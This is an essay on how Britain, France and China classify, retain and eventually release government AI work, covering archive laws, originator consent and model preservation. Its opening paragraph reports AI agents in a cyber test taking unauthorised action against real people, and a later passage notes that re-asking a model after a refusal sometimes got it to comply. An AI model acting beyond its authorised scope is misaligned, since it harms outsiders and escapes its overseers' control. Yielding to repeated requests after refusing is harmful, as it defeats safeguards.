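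The institute has also disclosed its own mistakes. In 2026 it found that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It released an account and a technical report on the exercise, which involved seven models and 122 runs. It promised to share more as it investigated, and a follow-up appeared in October. This is encouraging compared with the Foreign Office, which took decades to admit what it had at Hanslope Park, though the institute may have had little choice once outsiders were affected.

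The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's findings also inform work with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, who probably see more than the public does. By December 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 leading systems, but some of the results in the trends report came from only a subset of its tests. The other results aren't necessarily classified, since many may be unfinished or too dull to publish.

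### Mistral and the French armed forces

France has put more of its government AI work directly under the armed forces ministry. In 2024 the ministry set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, which runs a supercomputer built for classified work. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the Paris company best known for publishing the weights of many of its models. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies, including the CEA, access to Mistral's models and services.

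The agreement is public, but the armed forces don't have to disclose how they use the models. Suppose AMIAD takes a model that anyone can download and trains it further on classified sonar recordings. The original weights would stay public, even though officials could classify the adapted weights and any test results. Mistral would have to agree to work on the project, but it wouldn't necessarily receive the results. An archive might be free to open the adapted weights in 2076, if someone had kept them and they revealed nothing about equipment still in service.

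France handles civilian AI testing separately, through INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security created in 2025 that links existing public bodies. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, which also oversees defence secrecy, helps to steer it. People who deal with classified information every day therefore help decide what INESIA tests, though this doesn't make its work secret.

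### Open weights and travel limits in China

Chinese developers publish some of the most capable models that anyone can download. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that safeguards based on controlling access, such as monitoring users, don't reliably carry over to downloadable models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, asking again sometimes got it to comply.

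Formally, China can't classify these weights now because they are already public. The companies' decisions don't show whether the developers and officials decided that the models didn't meet the test of competitiveness, whether they thought that publishing them served China better, or whether nobody applied the 2015 rules.

China has meanwhile tightened its control over the people who build the models. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) relays two Bloomberg reports. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval before travelling abroad. By late September officials had told some founders and executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short holidays. This isn't a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers, but Bloomberg's sources expect the list to grow. China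 already had similar limits for nuclear scientists, key university researchers and heads of state-owned companies.

The two policies are fairly consistent. Published weights let others use a model but reveal little about the training data, the failed experiments or the tricks that made the training work. The engineers know these things and could tell a foreign employer.

The legal basis is less clear. A State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets officials stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that could endanger industrial or technological security. 吳 presents the regulation as the legal basis for further restrictions. But 宋 and 管 (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, an analysis from a Chinese law firm, conclude that it adds no general requirement for approval to leave. The regulation applies to people who have broken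 a rule, while the limits Bloomberg described apply to people who haven't been accused of anything. China's internet regulator also tried to reassure the public that ordinary travellers wouldn't be affected, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

The Chinese state had acted before the regulation took effect. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that studies trade controls, notes that in March 2026 officials reportedly barred the head of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, from leaving China while Meta was trying to buy the company. China blocked the sale in April.

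People with access to state secrets also need permission to travel, but Bloomberg's sources didn't say that officials had put the AI staff in that category. The category affects how easily the limits could be lifted, because a state secret should at least have an end point and a yearly review. Nobody has published an end date for the travel approvals, and an engineer can't cite a declassified report to show that the reason for them has gone. The limits could also backfire. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg suggested that ambitious researchers might now have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. Those who leave will take what they know with them.

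### How much is already secret

None of the three countries publishes a count of classified AI work. Britain comes closest, since its Intellectual Property Office (2019) says it publishes figures on national security patents every year. Those figures can't include a training method that a company never tried to patent, or a test report in a ministry's own files. GCHQ's AI research is even harder to measure, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to the agency.

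The French secrecy commission gives opinions only on documents that a court or a parliamentary committee chair has asked for, so its opinions would not mention an AI project that never led to a lawsuit or an inquiry.

China probably has the most complete figures. Under the 2015 rules, provinces and central ministries must report by 31 December each year which science and technology secrets they have created, changed or ended. The science ministry should therefore be able to work out how much AI research became secret in 2026 and how much stopped being secret, though the rules don't require it to share the figures with anyone else.

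## Which classified AI work could be reopened, and when

Suppose that in January 2027 a government team finishes testing a frontier AI model, one of the most capable available, and classifies the whole file. The file contains a copy of the model's weights, the developer's notes on how it trained the model, a report on a way the model found into power station control systems, a record of how the armed forces are using the model, and a two-page note from an American agency. The same file could exist in London, Paris or Beijing, but when it became available would vary greatly between the three.

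### The dates for a file from January 2027

The table applies the rules in force in December 2026 to this imaginary file. Its dates are not forecasts, because the rules may well change before most of those dates arrive. Since 1958, Britain has had a 50-year rule, then a 30-year rule, then a 20-year rule, and France rewrote its closure periods in 2008 and again in 2021.

| | Britain | France | China |
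|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary date | Due at the archive by January 2047 | Open to readers in January 2077 | Secrecy ends in January 2037, 2047 or 2057, depending on level |
| If officials act early | Any time | Any time | Any time, with a review every year |
| Example of a delay | Ten-year retention, to 2057 | A page added in 2032, to 2082 | "Highly secret" term extended by ten years, to 2057 |
| If it reveals intelligence methods | No fixed date | 2077, or later if they still have operational value | No fixed date if the official list makes them long-term |
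| Longest delay | Retention renewed without limit | Permanent closure | Term extended without limit |

In Britain, 2047 is only the deadline for transferring the file to The National Archives. If the file is still SECRET by then, the archive can't take it even as a closed record, and the ministry has to seek permission to keep it. Readers should still be able to find a retained file in the archive's catalogue and ask the ministry for it, unless the standing approval for intelligence records covers it. If later approvals also last ten years, the sixth will be in force in 2047.

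France's date is firmer but very late, at 50 years, though officials can set an earlier one when they classify a file. Chastagner (2021), in *Actualités juridiques*, explains that under France's secrecy instruction they write an expiry date on the document, which should fall well before the 50-year limit in the great majority of cases. If they wrote "2037", defence secrecy would no longer be a reason to refuse access from that year, though parts of the file might stay closed to protect commercial secrets or public security.

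A French researcher could also ask for early access. In 2007 the national archives granted it for 93.7% of the documents people requested, according to a 2008 report to the Assemblée nationale. But the largest group of applicants was amateur genealogists, and the refusal rate for the history of the Fifth Republic, France's political system since 1958, was 11.8%. Requests for classified AI files would presumably be refused more often. If a minister had deposited the papers under a special agreement, that minister would have to consent too.

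The earliest date in the table is 2037, for China's lowest secrecy level, 40 years before the French date. But a Chinese reader gains no right to see the file that year. The general opening date for archives would be 2052, and an archive could still judge the file unsuitable for opening.

### What fades and what stays dangerous

The training notes would probably lose their value first. If the computing power needed to match a given model kept halving every eight months, the pace RAND cites for 2012 to 2023, it would halve 15 more times by January 2037, and other developers could match the 2027 result with about 1/33,000 of the computing power. That pace cannot be relied on for so long, but even if each halving took two years, they would need only 1/32 of the computing power by 2037 and about 1/1,000 by 2047. Commercial confidentiality could easily outlast the security reason for secrecy.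 Britain's exemption for commercial interests would end in 2057, and France's closure period for commercial secrets in 2052.

Weights also lose their sensitivity quickly, because releasing an old model does little harm if anyone can already download a better one. But if the armed forces have trained a model further on secret material, its weights might have to stay secret for as long as that material does, because models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. Officials can't black out parts of a set of weights as they would a paragraph of a report, so they would have to release all of it or none, unless they were willing to alter the model.

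A security test result stays dangerous as long as its target remains vulnerable. If engineers repaired every affected power station by 2031, the report would be harmless 16 years before the British deadline. If one old nuclear plant couldn't be repaired, the report might still be dangerous in 2060. Flaws in encryption can matter even after everyone has replaced the faulty method, because somebody who recorded old messages could still use the flaw to read them.

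The military record contains two kinds of information. The first is technical detail, which stays sensitive while the system is in use. In France, how long it stays closed could depend on how the defence minister words the yearly list of protected equipment. The forces might replace the AI model in 2028 but fly the drone that carried it until 2080. If the list names only the drone, officials could argue that the model's operating procedures are part of the drone's and should stay closed too. The rest of the record would cover who approved the system, whom the forces used it against and what went wrong. After a few years, this information is more likely to be embarrassing than dangerous, and it is what the public has the strongest claim to see.

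| Part of the file | When the danger probably fades | What could delay release most |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Within a few years | Commercial confidentiality in Britain and France, a long-term listing in China |
| Model weights | Within several years, unless they contain secret data or weapons knowledge | Officials can't redact them |
| Security test result | When nobody uses the vulnerable system | British security exemption, French rule on similar sites still in use |
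| Military deployment record | When the forces retire the system | British defence exemption, French equipment list, Chinese long-term lists |

Better technology can also make an old file more sensitive. A reviewer redacting it in 2047 will have to allow for readers with that year's AI, which may be good at guessing what was removed.

### AI and France's permanent closure

France might never open some of its classified AI work. Under the wording reproduced in MSH Mondes' *Article L213-2* (2020), the country permanently closes information on weapons of mass destruction and on any other weapons whose "direct or indirect" effects are comparably destructive.

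A ministry could argue that an AI system able to seize control of a large dam or a nuclear plant is such a weapon, since "indirect" seems broad enough to cover destruction caused through someone else's machinery. It would have a much stronger argument, and might not have to show that AI is a weapon at all, if the transcript of the model's tests included correct instructions for making a nerve agent. The transcript would then contain information for making a chemical weapon, and it wouldn't matter that a machine had written it.

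On the other side, a general-purpose model, like a chemistry library, is not a weapon. French officials have also described the closure narrowly. Marion Veyssière, who testified about the nuclear test archives at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale in January 2025, said it was strictly limited to technical data on where weapons are and how to make them. It does not cover radiation doses, for example. A Sénat summary likewise describes it as limited to scientific or technical information on weapons of mass destruction.

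The history of the permanent closure supports the same conclusion. The 2008 report justified it on the ground that weapons information would obviously still be dangerous after several decades. The original bill would also have permanently closed records that put people such as intelligence agents at risk, but the report called this excessive and proposed 100 years instead. It defended the 50-year period for defence secrets on the ground that older ones are generally obsolete, which fits most AI work much better than the argument about weapons does. When Parliament wanted the closure to cover radiological weapons in 2021, it added them by name.

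Most of the file would probably open in 2077, with a few pages removed. Veyssière explained that weapons data can turn up in ordinary-looking documents, which is why archivists checked the nuclear test files one by one. They could remove the nerve agent transcript in the same way. The weights would be much harder to review, because the dangerous information isn't on any particular page and a reviewer can't ask the model every possible question. A cautious ministry might close them for good. An applicant could challenge that before CADA, the commission that handles disputes over access to official documents, and then in court. But the Conseil constitutionnel's limit on withholding what is already known might not help, because it concerned the 2021 extensions.

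### Records that stay with the company

These dates apply only if the government has the file. In Britain, a record held in a government department is a public record even if a company made it, so the ministry's copy of the weights would count. If the team had instead tested the model on the company's servers, the ministry would have a report but no weights to transfer in 2047. A schedule to the *Public Records Act 1958* includes a power to add further categories of record. Ministers could perhaps use it to cover some company records, but that wouldn't recover anything the company had already deleted.

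France has more ways to save private records. The state can give them protected status as historical archives, after which the owner can't alter, destroy or export them. An owner who objects can force a slower procedure, and the records' temporary protection may run out before that procedure ends. In 2008 the government proposed lengthening the temporary protection, but the Sénat removed the proposal. Under the rules described in the 2008 report, whoever runs a court-ordered sale of private archives must tell the archives administration at once, and the state can then buy them by matching the winning bid. This could help save an AI company's records if it went bankrupt. The state can also insist on copying records of historical interest before they leave the country, though the owner may refuse to let anyone read the copy.

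It is less certain whether these rules cover model weights. The French Parliament's *Loi n° 2008-696 du 15 juillet 2008 relative aux archives* (2008) deleted the word "material" from the definition of archives, which makes it easier to include things that exist only as data. But the procedures suit letters sold at auction, while an engineer can send weights abroad in an afternoon.

China can classify a company's own copy of AI work, so the secrecy on that copy can expire too. The company wouldn't then have to publish the work, and if it wanted to, the body that classified the work would have to review it first.

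### The American pages in a British file

The two-page American note might be the last part of the British file to open, because Britain would probably need American permission to release it. Under the principle of originator consent, the country that created a secret keeps control of it after sharing it.

The main British-American terms for sharing secrets are in a General Security Agreement from 1961, which Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) quotes. Each government must protect the other's secrets at least as well as the other does. It can use them only for the purpose they were shared for, and can't pass them to a third government without approval. The quoted terms don't mention release to the public. But a British ministry can hardly release an American secret and still protect it as well as the United States does, so in practice the document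 stays closed until the Americans agree.

The agreement was itself secret for decades. In March 2000, when it was about 39 years old, an MP asked for a copy. The defence minister John Spellar replied that it was classified and that both governments would have to agree to declassify it, according to Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament. Privacy International, a campaign group, and a clinic at Yale Law School sued four American agencies in July 2017, and the State Department released the agreement within months. The British-American signals intelligence agreement of 1955 stayed secret for almost as long. A stamp on NSA's *New UKUSA Agreement* (1955) shows that the agency approved it for release in April 2010.

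Originator control also applies to more than ordinary secret papers. Under a policy approved in August 1948 and published by the US State Department, each country was to try, on request, to keep secret any patent applications based on the other's information for as long as the country of origin wished. The UK Government's *UK USA Amendment Agreement Atomic Energy Mutual Defense Purposes* (2024) replaced "communicating or transferring Party" with "originating Party" in the general terms of the two countries' nuclear agreement. The amended agreement also covers exchanges of controlled unclassified information, so lowering a page's classification may not be enough to allow its release.

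If the ministry asked about its American note in 2047, Washington could approve release immediately. Otherwise, the ordinary American rule would declassify the original at the end of 2052, if it had permanent historical value. If American officials succeeded in classing it as a key design concept for a weapon of mass destruction, it could stay secret until about 2102.

The result also depends on who supplied the information. If an American company described its model directly to Britain's AI Security Institute, the institute would mainly have to consider the company's commercial interests. If the same facts came from an American agency, originator consent would apply. The direct route may become less reliable. Conner says it is unknown whether the new American evaluation framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

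Britain's agreement with France is more explicit. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement concerning the Mutual Protection of Classified Information* (2012) forbids either country to publish the other's secrets, or change their markings, without written consent. The receiving country must return top-level documents when it no longer needs them and destroy those at the next two levels down. A historian who opened the British file in 2047 might therefore find any French pages gone and have to wait until 2077 for the originals.

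Originator consent encourages allies to share more intelligence by letting them control what happens to it, and it can protect people as well as secrets. Privacy International gives the example of Maher Arar. Canada passed inaccurate intelligence about him to the United States, which detained him and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. But the group also says governments have applied the rule to their own oversight bodies, which then need a foreign agency's permission to examine what their own agencies received. It suggests an explicit exception for oversight bodies in both countries, which seems reasonable because they can examine a document without publishing it.

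### Keeping a model that still runs

Storing the weights would be easy. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it in 2077 would be much harder, because even perfectly preserved weights are unusable without the right code, the other software that code depends on, and suitable chips.

Archives already have trouble with older media. At the January 2025 hearing, the French armed forces' image archive reported that it had 135 films connected with the nuclear tests and that visitors could watch 62 of them on site. The inquiry's rapporteur, Mereana Reid Arbelot, remembered seeing reels stored in disorder. Its vice-president, Dominique Voynet, regretted that many records had disappeared, including ships' logs. Seemingly trivial weather entries in such logs could now help to identify who was exposed to fallout.

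The equivalents for an AI test are the exact prompts, the version of the code and the settings. A reader in 2047 would badly misunderstand the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy results without knowing that testers had switched off the models' safeguards. If an archive can't afford to keep everything working, it should probably put the transcripts and settings first, because people can read those even if the model no longer runs.

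Readers may also need someone to explain the files. An engineer who was 30 in 2027 would be 50 at the British deadline in 2047 and 80 when the French file opened. A former British intelligence officer would still need permission to discuss the file in 2047, even if it was open. France's defence archives have recorded testimony from admirals and generals who were at the nuclear test sites, and some of it is already available. Governments could also interview AI engineers within a few years and keep the recordings as secret as the files.

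### Leaks and rediscovery

Leaks, rival researchers and openly released weights will probably end secrecy about a model's general abilities long before 2037. If open Chinese models stay only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, by the end of 2027 anyone could download a model with roughly the hacking ability of the one in the file.

But much of the file concerns decisions and events, which nobody can rediscover through research. Another team that found the same attack on a control system still couldn't work out when ministers learned of the danger, how long they took to warn the power companies or whom the armed forces used the model against. A leak could reveal some of this, but leaks are usually incomplete, and they are hard to verify when the government refuses to discuss them.

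Independent discovery also requires someone free to look and publish. If every developer able to find a result accepted a restriction like the NSA's reported pause on cryptography research, the result could stay hidden for much longer than past experience suggests. Open Chinese models make this less likely, but their developers could stop publishing them.

Even after the knowledge gets out, the state may keep its controls, as GCHQ did for two decades after outsiders published public-key cryptography. If the power station report leaked in 2028, the British copy would still be marked SECRET, and a French engineer who confirmed its contents could still face prosecution. The people who knew most about the test could not correct mistakes in the press. Conversely, a Chinese file could stop being secret in 2037 without anyone outside the ministry learning what was in it.

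### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is an expiry date that officials set when they classify something. China requires an end point of some kind, and France has both the date on the document and the 50-year limit. According to Chastagner, the French instruction also includes several review clauses. Britain has only its optional embargo marking.

Ten years of classification is too long for most AI work. A better default would be two or three years, renewable if officials gave written reasons. Britain already reviews secret patent applications at least once a year, so this should be practical for a limited number of AI files. The main risk is that a busy official would let the classification of something dangerous expire, which is a good reason to exclude instructions for making weapons of mass destruction from automatic expiry. Long extensions also need an upper limit. An amendment in the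 Assemblée nationale proposed capping France's at 100 years, but the 2021 law has no such limit.

Expiry works best alongside outside review, because officials can always renew a classification. Britain's Information Commissioner can order a department to disclose a record but has no such power over GCHQ, MI5 or MI6. French applicants can go to court, although a judge can't order a minister to declassify anything. In China, the secrecy administration makes the final decision. None of these reviewers is likely to know much about AI. The most useful precedent is the access given to Yvette Tommasini, the Polynesian representative who was cleared to read even the permanently closed nuclear papers. A few cleared AI researchers from outside government could do similar work on test files, if they could run the models as well as read the reports.

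Governments could also settle originator consent when they exchange information. The British-French agreement already requires each side to tell the other when a classification changes. An ally sending a note about an AI model in 2027 could agree at the time that the recipient may release the note in 2032 unless the ally objects. The recipient would then not have to find the right foreign official to ask 20 years later.

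Preservation has to start much earlier than release, and France has the strongest rules for it. A French public body needs the archives administration's agreement before it destroys records, while a British department mostly decides for itself, under guidance from The National Archives. China's expiry dates for secrecy don't ensure that anyone keeps an old model working. The best time to save the weights, code, settings and transcripts is when the test ends, and the simplest way would be to give an archive a sealed copy. French archives can take classified documents if officials have identified them and set them apart within the file. Britain would need a secure store outside The National Archives for anything still SECRET, and someone to check every few years that the model still runs.
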